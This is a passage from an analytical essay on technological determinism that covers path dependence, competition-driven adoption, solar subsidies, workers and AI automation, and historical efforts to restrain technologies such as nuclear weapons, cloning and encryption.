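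None of this happens when popularity makes a technology less attractive. For example, hydroelectric power gets more expensive as people use up the best dam sites. The leader then loses its appeal, and the two technologies divide the market predictably. With increasing returns, a forecaster who knows everybody's tastes and costs can predict that one technology will take over, but not which. Arthur adds that the winner may be the worse technology in the long run, and that small taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

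The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected to the claim that a worse technology can win. In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait, nobody owns the technologies, and payoffs depend only on past adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that in real markets a company that owned the better technology could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that this requires somebody to know early which technology will prove better, and that in typical cases of path dependence nobody knew.

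### Keyboards, railways and reactors

The best-known case is QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. In the economist Paul David's account, its designers were partly trying to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming. Typing schools then happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. By the time August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, QWERTY was too well established to be replaced.

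Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments in Dvorak's favour were dubious. They cited studies that found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most for his layout, too little to justify retraining. As Puffert notes, they never answered David's point about the typing schools, though they suggested that manufacturers could have offered training. Donald Norman, an expert on ergonomics, puts the disadvantage of QWERTY at about 10%. So the choice of layout may well be a product of history, but any resulting disadvantage seems to have been small.

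Railway gauge is a clearer example of accident. Over half the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway with that gauge. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to Puffert, many engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but don't think the benefits would justify the cost of conversion.

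Nuclear reactors are a higher-stakes example. Most use ordinary "light" water to cool the core, a design engineers adapted from submarines. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the United States hurried this design into civilian use to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power during the Cold War. Experience with light water then made it the sensible choice for each new plant, although Cowan saw scientific reasons to think other designs could have become better with as much development. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* supports part of this account, noting that in the early years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

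Some evidence counts against Cowan's claim that another reactor design would have been better. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that light-water reactors outperformed the alternatives in rounds of government tests, after which the Atomic Energy Commission narrowed the field before commercial competition began. Scientific American reports an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists which found that the non-light-water designs now in development are no better than light-water reactors. Neither finding refutes Cowan. He would expect light water to win early tests because the Navy had already worked on it extensively, and designs that nobody has built in large numbers still lack the decades of experience that he thought decisive. But his claim is also untested. The evidence that light water had an early lead is strong, but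 the evidence that this lead resulted in the wrong choice of reactor is much weaker.

In all three cases, chance affected the form a technology took, but people would have had typewriters, railways and nuclear electricity anyway. The form can still matter a great deal, because a reactor's design determines what kinds of accident it can have and what waste it leaves.

### Isolated civilisations

Comparing civilisations that had no contact with one another is the closest available substitute for rerunning history. It avoids the main weakness of multiple discovery as evidence, which is that the discoverers had usually read the same journals.

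Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spanish, who met in 1519 after their societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, cities with street grids around central plazas, currency, dyed cotton cloth and monumental stone buildings. Both had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem societies face.

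Drago replies with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had paved causeways, one of them over 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas only as pack animals. He concludes that either societies can choose what to develop or the best solution doesn't always get invented. Either would be a problem for strong determinism. However, wheelbarrows might have been little use on steep or muddy paths.

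The comparison is also weaker than it looks because Barnett and colleagues chose the similarities after the fact. The Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of them. Some of the similarities are really between other societies. The Spanish got the concept of zero from India by way of the Arab world, so its independent inventors were Indian and Mesoamerican. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica, and the Incas governed an empire using knotted cords instead of writing. The comparison is good evidence that people tend to arrive at farming, cities and record-keeping, but poor evidence for a fixed timetable or a single design.

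A determinist might answer that we can learn little about modern societies from ancient ones. Heilbroner argued this in his later work, holding that capitalism acts as a force field that gives technical change a more regular path. Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that there is no principled way to exclude premodern cases. It is circular to define "real" civilisations as the ones with writing and stone monuments and then say that all civilisations develop those things. Cahokia, in North America, had a complex hierarchy without writing. We also cannot count only the societies that led towards the Industrial Revolution, because historians disagree about whether its main cause was coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement.

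Maas also points to a bias in the evidence. In the second century the Kushan empire built a wooden tower at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but it burned down and left little trace. Some other unusual technologies have probably disappeared from the record in the same way, which would make the past look more uniform than it was.

Maas is right that anyone who counts the Aztecs' street grids as evidence of convergence should also count their lack of carts against it. But Heilbroner's objection still limits what we can infer. Premodern divergence shows that several ways of doing things were workable, but it is weaker evidence of how many would survive when firms and states can copy whatever works best. On the other hand, a connected world has a single history, so an accidental early lead that would once have spread across one region can now spread everywhere.

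### Directed technical change and solar power

Governments can create early leads deliberately. The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, which he developed most fully in 2002, explains how. Inventors choose between two kinds of technology, each of which works with a different input, such as skilled or unskilled labour. Call the inputs Z and L. The relative reward for inventing is

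V_Z / V_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

Here V is the value of an invention to its owner, p is the price of the goods each technology helps make, Z and L are the amounts of the two inputs, and β is a production parameter between 0 and 1. Inventors therefore earn more where prices are higher and where the invention can be used by more people or with more resources. Suppose β is 1/2 and there is four times as much L as Z. At equal prices, an invention for Z earns a quarter as much as one for L. If a subsidy doubles the relative price that producers of Z goods receive, the ratio becomes 2² × 1/4 = 1, so the two earn the same.

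Scarcity of an input can both encourage and discourage the invention of technology that uses it, because scarcity raises the price but shrinks the market. Acemoglu showed that the market effect is stronger when one input can easily replace the other. In 2012, he and three colleagues applied the theory to clean and dirty energy, adding the assumption that researchers build on existing knowledge in their own field. Because dirty technology starts out more advanced, inventors keep improving it unless governments intervene. A carbon tax and a research subsidy can redirect them to clean technology, and if clean energy is a good enough substitute, governments can withdraw the support once clean technology has caught up.

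Solar power is the best example of this. The first important customers for solar cells were satellite builders in the late 1950s, who would pay almost any price. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which enlarged the market. Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production. In 2019 dollars, a solar module cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and about $0.38 in 2019. The price fell by about 20% each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce a price by almost 90%.

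Drago uses renewable energy to show that people can steer technology, and he is broadly right. The investment bank Lazard estimated that, without subsidies, electricity from a new large American solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 and $40 in 2019, while electricity from a new coal plant stayed at about $110. But Drago overstates the success of renewables when he says they provide close to half of all electricity. They provided about a third in 2024, and much of that came from hydroelectric dams, an old technology.

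Cheap solar power may always have been possible, and subsidies may only have brought it forward, as weak determinism would predict. The link between price and capacity doesn't measure how much the subsidies achieved, because falling prices also led people to install more panels. But without customers willing to pay hundreds of dollars per megawatt-hour, manufacturers would have had far less opportunity to learn. A delay of even 20 years would have meant 20 more years of building coal and gas plants.

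### AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will help workers at first but expect it to replace them later. They give the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster, but somebody still has to be there. A robot that works alone removes this limit, so a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a worker costs $40 an hour and completes three tasks an hour with an AI assistant that costs $5 an hour. Each task then costs $15. A system that works alone would attract few buyers at $20 a task but many at $10. Wages don't limit how far that system's price can fall, but they would keep the cost of an assisted task at $13.33 or more even if the assistant were free, unless the worker became faster or accepted lower pay.

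This is a strong argument wherever AI can do the whole job equally well and customers don't care who does it. It is weaker where the law requires a person to take responsibility, or where people want to deal with a person. Assistants can also eliminate jobs, so even if people built only assistants, some occupations might need far fewer workers. For example, if ten accountants each become ten times as productive and demand for their work only doubles, two of them can do all of it.

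Drago thinks that assistive AI could compete with AI that replaces workers. He argues that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so what they choose to work on matters. He expects workers who face replacement to pay for tools that keep them employed, and because there are more individual customers than companies, the makers of those tools may learn faster, as solar manufacturers did. He suggests building two kinds of AI: models that serve one person and draw on that person's own knowledge, and powerful systems for narrow fields, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks this work should start now, because people who have lost their income cannot buy tools. Drago's company builds such personal models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

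Part of Drago's case is out of date. In 2025 he argued that assistants had an advantage because AI agents were unreliable, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the tasks models can complete half the time is growing quickly. Models that can do longer tasks on their own also make scarce human talent less of a constraint. Drago admits that assistance may not stay competitive on every task forever. His argument is more convincing about the next several years than about the long run.

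Directed technical change suggests that replacing labour attracts so much investment because wages are the largest cost in most economies, which makes the potential market enormous. Tax policy adds to the incentive. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more and equipment and software at 10% or less. Changing those rates would change the relative reward for each kind of AI, but the effect would shrink if automation kept getting cheaper.

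The hardware and model designs behind current AI were partly accidental. Companies developed graphics processors for video games, but the chips also suited neural networks. In 2012 a neural network trained on two of them won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field turned to neural networks. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. The transformer also suited these chips, because it processes the words of a text in parallel during training, while many earlier designs processed them one at a time.

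Maas mentions Hooker's idea as a possible case of lock-in, though not really a permanent one, which seems right. Weather forecasting and physics also need fast parallel arithmetic, so somebody would probably have built similar chips even without video games, perhaps years later. Other model designs have performed almost as well as transformers at moderate sizes, which suggests that fluent language models do not depend on one architecture. But companies now design chips and transformers to suit each other, and each year of this makes it more expensive to try something else.

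### Differential technological development

If people cannot prevent a technology forever but can affect when it arrives, they can try to develop its safeguards first. In 2002 Bostrom named this policy "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He suggested, for example, promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

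The policy makes sense under weak determinism. If the order of inventions were fixed, nobody could change it. If people could easily give up any technology they disliked, they would have less need to prepare for its arrival. The policy also requires that the protective technology does not depend on the dangerous one, and that there is enough time between them. Drago observes that the world had a long time between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change to develop clean energy, and he fears that AI will leave much less.

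It is also hard to tell which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses several that informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield defends a country, but may also tempt it to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or might give companies and governments power over their users. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because he thought it could help manage the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. He recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds keep reassessing whether a line of work reduces risk.

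## Competition as the force that drives adoption

Prerequisites limit what people can build, and early leads influence which design they settle on. Neither explains why a society would adopt a technology that many of its members dislike. Determinists need a cause that works even on people who would rather refuse, and for much of the twentieth century they did not name one. Lewis Mumford wrote about "the Machine", and Ellul about technique, almost as if these abstractions made decisions. Critics replied that historians who study any actual decision find only people with interests and ideas.

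Forecasters also need to know what causes a trend, so that they can check whether the cause is still present. Otherwise, they cannot tell when the trend will stop.

Dafoe argues that competition drives adoption. He accepts White's remark that a new device merely opens a door, but he told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He gives the example of farming, which spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy. A plausible reason is that farmland feeds far more people than the same area of forest, so farmers could outnumber and displace the foragers around them even if no one wanted that result.

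### Three conditions and what follows from them

Dafoe set out the theory in *On Technological Determinism*, which the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* published in 2015. He calls it military-economic adaptationism. It has three conditions:

1. Groups compete militarily or economically, and the competition is intense and prolonged.
2. Technology makes new arrangements possible. An arrangement here means a set of machines together with the institutions and habits that people need to use them.
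3. Some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them an advantage in the competition.

If all three hold, advantageous arrangements spread more than others, because groups without them copy them, lose resources to groups that have them, or disappear. Over time the surviving groups become adapted to the competition. A long-run trend appears only in traits that selection keeps favouring. Weapon range is probably one such trait, but tall city walls helped defenders only until their enemies had good cannon, which made the walls easy targets.

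A simple model of selection shows why the competition has to be both intense and prolonged. Suppose a share p of the population lives in groups with some arrangement, and these groups grow faster than the rest by a rate s each year. After t years,

p_t / (1 − p_t) = p_0 / (1 − p_0) × e^(st)

For the share to rise from 1% to 99%, st has to reach about 9.2. That takes 184 years if the advantage is 5% a year, 920 years at 1%, and over 9,000 years at 0.1%. If an arrangement helps by 1% a year for a century and then hurts by 1% a year for another century, its share ends where it began. Copying can make the spread much faster, since a government can adopt a rival's methods in a decade. But a weak advantage, or one that keeps changing direction, leaves people free to choose between arrangements for a very long time.

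### Free choices and regular results

Road traffic shows how small-scale freedom and large-scale regularity can both be real. A passenger sees a driver choose when to leave, which lane to take and whether to stop for coffee, and can explain each choice by the driver's reasons. An engineer who studies the whole city can still predict that the main road will be full at half past eight. That prediction is compatible with drivers making their own choices, and one driver's reasons cannot refute it.

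The same can be true of states. Suppose 20 rival states each have a 10% chance per decade of adopting some new military technology, and they decide independently. Any one state will very probably refuse, and a historian of that state would rightly find that its leaders had a real choice. But the chance that at least one of the 20 adopts it is 88% within ten years and 98.5% within twenty. Once one state has adopted it, the others decide under pressure from a better-armed rival.

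Dafoe gives another reason why close-up studies find so much choice. Wars are common over a thousand years of history but rare in the few years that a detailed case study covers. However, the calculation about the 20 states depends heavily on the assumption that they decide independently, and it would no longer hold if they made an agreement with each other.

### Adapting before defeat

Most groups change before they are defeated. Dafoe explains this with vicarious selection, an idea he takes from a historian's work on aircraft design. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel, which imitates the conditions a real wing would face, so they can discard most of the bad designs without building and crashing aeroplanes. Similarly, a general staff that studies a neighbour's new artillery, or a company that studies a competitor's factory, can adapt before it suffers a loss.

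Once people have absorbed an external threat, competition can shape their behaviour even during long periods of peace, but this makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe concedes that one could equally well attribute their behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. People may also misjudge the threat. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and warns that military historians can slip into determinist explanations without noticing. If leaders overrate a weapon, they may all buy it even though it gives none of them an advantage. This would look like adaptation, but a shared belief would be causing it, and the purchases could stop if that belief changed.

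### British electricity

Dafoe takes his first case from Thomas Hughes's history of electric power. Britain began with many small power stations under local control. Hughes thought this suited a country attached to local government, even though larger, linked systems would have produced cheaper power. In Dafoe's paper, Britain could afford its preference until the First World War made the inefficiency too costly. (In his interview he moved the change to the Second World War, but the national grid was already running by then.)

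*Security of Supply* (Coleman, 2019), a history of the grid that draws on government archives, gives good evidence of the wartime pressure. Electricity powered the new munitions factories, and coal and labour were short. In October 1915, Birmingham stopped its trams to keep its factories supplied. In May 1916, the Board of Trade urged neighbouring undertakings to connect their systems, and the Ministry of Munitions decided who could have new generators. By the end of the war, generating capacity had almost doubled, and 95% of munitions factories took their power from central stations.

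But the war did not produce a grid. William McLellan, who directed electricity supply at the Ministry of Munitions, reported that lack of time had often forced him to extend "existing uneconomical and wrongly situated power stations". He also complained that engineers at small stations agreed with centralisation in theory but opposed it in practice, because it would reduce their authority. In 1919 the government appointed Electricity Commissioners to coordinate supply, but the Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* notes that they had no compulsory powers. Local undertakings could merge voluntarily, but very few did, according to Western Power Distribution, a regional electricity company. According to the company National Grid, the law that created the grid came in 1926, after a committee under Lord Weir had proposed a "national gridiron".

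That was eight years after the war ended. The war strengthened the case for centralisation and gave people like McLellan influence over policy, but peacetime politics determined when the small systems lost their independence.

Coleman's evidence also suggests that competition still mattered in peacetime. Wartime committees argued that British industry would need cheap electricity to compete after the war, and Coleman thinks governments cared even more about keeping the supply secure, partly against air attack. This looks like vicarious selection. But governments also worried about strikes, sabotage and accidents, and Parliament approved the grid in the year of the General Strike. A government with no foreign rivals would therefore have had some of the same reasons to build the grid.

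### Japan without wars

Dafoe's other case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867. As he tells it, Japan had firearms when the period began and then "uninvented" them by gathering the gunsmiths in one place and paying them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. It kept its samurai order for about two centuries. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships, two of them steamers, to demand that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to return with more. Fifteen years later, the Meiji Restoration brought in a government that set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Most societies imitate powerful neighbours early, from fear or admiration, so it is hard to say what forced them to change. Dafoe finds Japan an unusually clean case because Perry's ships forced the change.

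Later historians have shown that the part about guns is largely false. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the story's popularity in English to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and reports that Japanese historians reject his argument because it lacks evidence. Domain records show large numbers of guns in private hands. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. After villagers around Shimabara and Amakusa fought a large uprising in 1637–38, one of the lords confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them.

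The controls had other aims. A "sword hunt" edict of 1588 ordered villagers to hand over all their weapons, but Enomoto explains that officials mainly used it to stop villagers carrying swords in public, a practice that marked someone as a warrior. Domains kept detailed registers of guns, while villages controlled them from day to day and decided who could be trusted with one. Lords and villagers also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesters sometimes brought guns, but fired them as signals. Howell argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that for much of the period people saw guns as farm tools for killing or scaring off animals that damaged crops. Guns clearly became weapons again only from the 1840s, when villagers feared bandits and masterless samurai.

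Guns in Japan did stop improving. The shogunate controlled the main workshops and restricted sales. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, but by about 1700 they made 500 or fewer a year. A Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock, a newer European type, in 1721, but it remained a curiosity. Most of the guns in use were old matchlocks or copies of them.

The corrected history still supports Dafoe's theory. Large-scale fighting in Japan ended in 1638, rival lords no longer had to keep up with one another, and military technology stopped advancing, while European states kept fighting and improving theirs. But the correction means that Japan is not an example of a society that gave up a decisive weapon and forgot how to make it. People kept guns because they were useful against boar and deer. This change in use fits weak determinism, which leaves open how people use a technology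 even when its arrival is inevitable.

The case also shows how hard it is to predict when competition will force a change. If two economies start out equal and one grows 1% a year faster, it will be more than eight times as large after 215 years, the time from 1638 to 1853. A gap like that could hardly stay harmless forever. But someone who predicted in 1640 that foreign competition would eventually force Japan to change would have been right without having any idea when. Wiblin, Dafoe's interviewer, pointed out that the sea gave Japan time that a state on the Asian steppe would not have had.

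### When nature decides and when rules decide

Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism. In the general theory, something always selects among the arrangements people try, whether war, trade, the taste of customers or the approval of colleagues. Constructivist explanations work well when the selection comes from taste or approval. The kinds of competition differ in how much the winner depends on nature rather than on social rules.

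| Kind of competition | What decides the winner | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in an environment | Climate, soil, disease | Their own behaviour, but hardly ever the test |
| War | Largely physical facts, such as range, speed and numbers | Alliances, treaties, whether to fight at all |
| Trade | Costs, under laws on property, tax and labour | Many of the rules |
| Status, art and fashion | Other people's opinions | Almost everything |

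A society that faces frequent war has little freedom to choose worse guns, because no law can change how far a shell flies. Markets are different because governments write many of their rules. In 1800, a mill owner who refused to employ children had higher costs than one who employed them. A law that bound every mill in the country removed that disadvantage and still let the mills compete in other ways. Foreign mills could still undercut them, so rules work best when they cover every competitor.

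On this view, technological determinism is stronger where competition is stronger. It was strong in sixteenth-century Japan, when warlords fought constantly and adopted guns within a few years of seeing them, and weak there a century later. People can also weaken it deliberately, as the shoguns did by ending the wars between lords. A forecaster therefore has to ask how strong competition is in a particular place and period, and whether anyone is likely to change it.

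### Is the theory too easy to confirm?

Dafoe's theory risks producing what biologists critical of adaptationism call "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features. Biologists can easily invent an advantage to explain any trait that survived. A determinist can likewise claim that any technology that spread was advantageous, and explain any failure to spread by saying that competition was too weak or had not lasted long enough. Dafoe does not say how long "prolonged" competition must last, so a determinist could have defended the theory at any time during Japan's two centuries of peace.

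The history of electricity shows how such a story can mislead. *Networks of Power?* (Gooday and Harrison Moore, 2021) says that energy histories have traditionally treated electrification as inevitable, on the grounds that only large grids could bring cheap power to the masses. It does not dispute that grids were efficient, but argues that efficiency can explain adoption only where a large grid was already available to everyone. The first customers had no such grid, so they must have had other reasons for taking up electricity.

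The theory can still be tested if its defenders specify in advance what advantage the technology gives, which groups are really competing, and how soon holdouts should adopt it or lose ground. Dafoe's two cases are not such a test, since he chose both knowing how they ended. They show how competition can override what people want, but not how often it does.

### Milder competition and better coordination

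Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world has much more of a shared culture than it had a century ago. He thinks the pressure survives in a weaker form, because claims that a country is falling behind an adversary can still persuade its politicians to act. But Wiblin doubts that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, designs its cities or its housing policy with invasion in mind.

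Less efficient ways of life can last where losing a competition no longer means being conquered. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues that accepts much of technological determinism, gives the example of the Amish, who refuse much modern technology and live inside the most powerful country in the world. The essay argues that somebody would have conquered such a society in a feudal age. The Amish depend on a state that other people defend with modern weapons, so their example shows that a protected minority can opt out but is weaker evidence that a great power could.

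The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a deeper objection, also in reply to Barnett and colleagues. Kulveit accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now, but argues that its capacity to act on shared intentions has been growing and may grow further. A civilisation that could act deliberately as a whole could choose which technologies to develop. Kulveit expects the outcome to depend on a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

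Dafoe's theory allows for this. If all the competitors bind themselves to the same rules, his condition of intense competition fails and the rest no longer follows. In the example of the 20 states, adoption was nearly certain because each state decided separately. If the states agree and can check on one another, they in effect make a single decision, and the chance of adoption in a decade could fall back towards 10%. If even two states stay outside the agreement, the chance that at least one of them adopts is 19%, and adoption by either would put the members back under competitive pressure. The Tokugawa peace failed in this way because it covered everyone in Japan but did not bind foreign powers. A worldwide agreement would have no outsiders, but it would need a means of enforcement that did not rely on a military government like the shogunate.

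Kulveit gives no measure of how fast coordination is improving, and coordination could also get worse. But Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on coordination staying poor more or less permanently, and they have not shown that it will.

### What to measure in AI

Companies and governments often describe AI as a race, but that description does not show how strongly competition selects for adoption. The most useful measure would be how much a company or state loses by delaying. For a company that releases a model six months after its rivals, this means how many customers it loses and whether it gets them back. For a state whose armed forces adopt a system two years late, it means whether they are worse off for two years or permanently. Delay does little harm if followers can catch up cheaply by copying, but the pressure to adopt is much greater if having a lead makes it easier to extend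 it.

The source of the advantage also matters. No court can remove the advantage of an AI system that finds flaws in an enemy's software, but a liability law could end the advantage of one that is profitable because its maker pays nothing for the harm it causes. Researchers could estimate how much of the return on each kind of AI would remain under different laws, and use the result to place it nearer to war or to fashion on Dafoe's scale. They would need a separate estimate for each design, since competition might strongly favour capable AI in general but have little effect on whether developers choose a version that people can easily supervise.

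The number of independent decision-makers also matters. Few organisations can pay to train the largest models, which makes agreement easier than it would be among hundreds, but the number rises as costs fall. Formal models of races usually take such quantities as given, so their results are only as reliable as the estimates used.

Finally, researchers would need to compare what leaders believe will happen to those who fall behind with what actually happens to them. Vicarious selection works through beliefs, so a government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive lead will behave like one that is right. Better information could slow the race without a treaty if the belief is wrong, but it will speed up the race if the belief is right.

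## Attempts to stop or delay a technology

If rivals could reliably agree to hold back a technology, competition would not force any of them to adopt it. Barnett and colleagues believe that attempts to hold technologies back "only delay the inevitable". They acknowledge that people have held some back, and they offer an explanation of which ones.

### When restraint should work

Barnett and colleagues think people can restrain a technology if something else does the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Countries can refuse nuclear power, for example, because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. They also think restraint is possible when the benefits come slowly, as with human cloning, which would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive advantage even if scientists perfected it. But when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else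 provides, they expect every attempt to prevent it to fail, as attempts to prevent nuclear weapons did. They put AI in this last group, because it could raise productivity in almost every field and a country without it would soon fall behind.

On this argument, a country that bans a technology gives up only the technology's advantage over the next best option, which can be far smaller than its total value. If a reactor produces electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant at $70, a country that bans reactors gives up $10 per megawatt-hour, although electricity is worth much more than that to its users.

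### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power had an early success in 1964, when a Californian utility gave up its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy has produced none since 1990. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to close all its reactors, and closed the last in 2023. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the value that countries gave up by resisting nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

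The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but its safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, as the AI Impacts researcher Korzekwa explains in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). From about 1970, regulation and public opposition also reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. If costs fell by 20% each time capacity doubled, and opposition kept capacity at an eighth of what it would otherwise have been, the industry would miss three doublings and its costs would be almost twice as high (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95). Someone who looked only at those costs might conclude that reactors were never worth building. Nielsen makes the more general point that public sentiment can change a technology's commercial potential.

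The availability of substitutes also doesn't explain which countries refuse a technology. Neither France nor Italy had much coal or oil of its own, yet France came to produce about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Italy could refuse nuclear power because other fuels were available, but it did so for political reasons.

### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test because no other weapon is comparable. Nobody stopped the United States from building the bomb in 1945 or the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949. But after that, the bomb spread much more slowly than informed people feared. In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them.

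Kennedy was warning of what could happen if governments failed to act, so the gap between his figure and the outcome partly reflects what they did. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. The United States promised to defend its allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

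*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If each belonged to a different state, 71% to 76% of those states have no nuclear weapons today. Some of these states only discussed a programme, so these percentages overstate how often a state turned down a bomb it could have had.

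A determinist can answer that American protection gave allies a substitute for their own bombs, which is plausible for Japan or West Germany. But diplomats created this substitute on purpose, just as governments later made solar power a better substitute for coal. If policy can produce substitutes, people may later be able to restrain a technology that has no substitute today.

The history of nuclear weapons therefore supports determinism about whether a technology arrives, but counts against it about how widely the technology spreads. Whether arrival or spread matters more depends on how much harm a single holdout can do. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen discusses, Bostrom wrote that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was still too dismissive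 of imperfect bans, since a lock on the front door is worth having even if a determined burglar can get past it. Korzekwa worries that AI may be more like the nanobots, because one very powerful AI system might endanger everybody, whereas two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed an agreement against cloning people, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States has no federal ban. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child.

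Barnett and colleagues call the lack of human clones a genuine counterexample but discount it because only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They are right that it reveals little about technologies with large and immediate benefits. Few people want a clone when they can have a child in other ways, and nobody has shown that cloning would be safe. However, on their account, if cloning would take a century to give anyone an advantage, the lack of clones cannot count against determinism during the lifetime of anyone now arguing about it.

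### Encryption in the 1990s

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. American law treated such software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip, which the government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials obtain the key.

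Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years. That is true of the Clipper chip, but the export rules lasted until January 2000, almost nine years after PGP appeared. The rules did little to stop foreigners who wanted strong encryption, since software was free to copy and programmers outside the United States could write their own. But they did change the encryption that most people used. American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad, and in 2015, 15 years after the rules ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weakened encryption.

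A trained AI model is also easy to copy, but the equipment for making advanced chips is not. Nielsen notes that one company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, and that the United States used this to restrict sales to China from 2018. Nielsen thinks rivals could eventually copy the machines, though it might take them more than a decade. Encryption is therefore a better guide to what happens after somebody releases a model than to whether governments could limit who trains the next one.

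### The nuclear-powered missile

From 1957 the United States developed a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which would let it fly almost without limit. Engineers ran a full-scale engine on the ground in May 1964, and the Pentagon cancelled the project that July. Ballistic missiles could reach the same targets much faster, and nobody could find a safe place to test a missile with radioactive exhaust. Maas lists the missile among the weapons the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. In October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 14,000 kilometres.

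This supports the idea that somebody eventually picks up an abandoned technology, though the delay lasted 61 years. Maas's list includes a similar case closer to AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied work such as simulating nuclear explosions. Companies later achieved many of the programme's aims by a different route. In both cases one organisation lost interest. Getting every organisation to hold back is much harder.

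### How researchers chose their cases

It is easy to compile a list of either failed or successful bans. Barnett and colleagues add two failures to those above: the attempts of Catholic monarchs to control printing, and Britain's ban on exporting machinery, which smugglers defeated. They don't say how they chose these examples. Printing is an odd example of failure, because the monarchs wanted to control what people printed rather than abolish the press, and Spain stayed Catholic.

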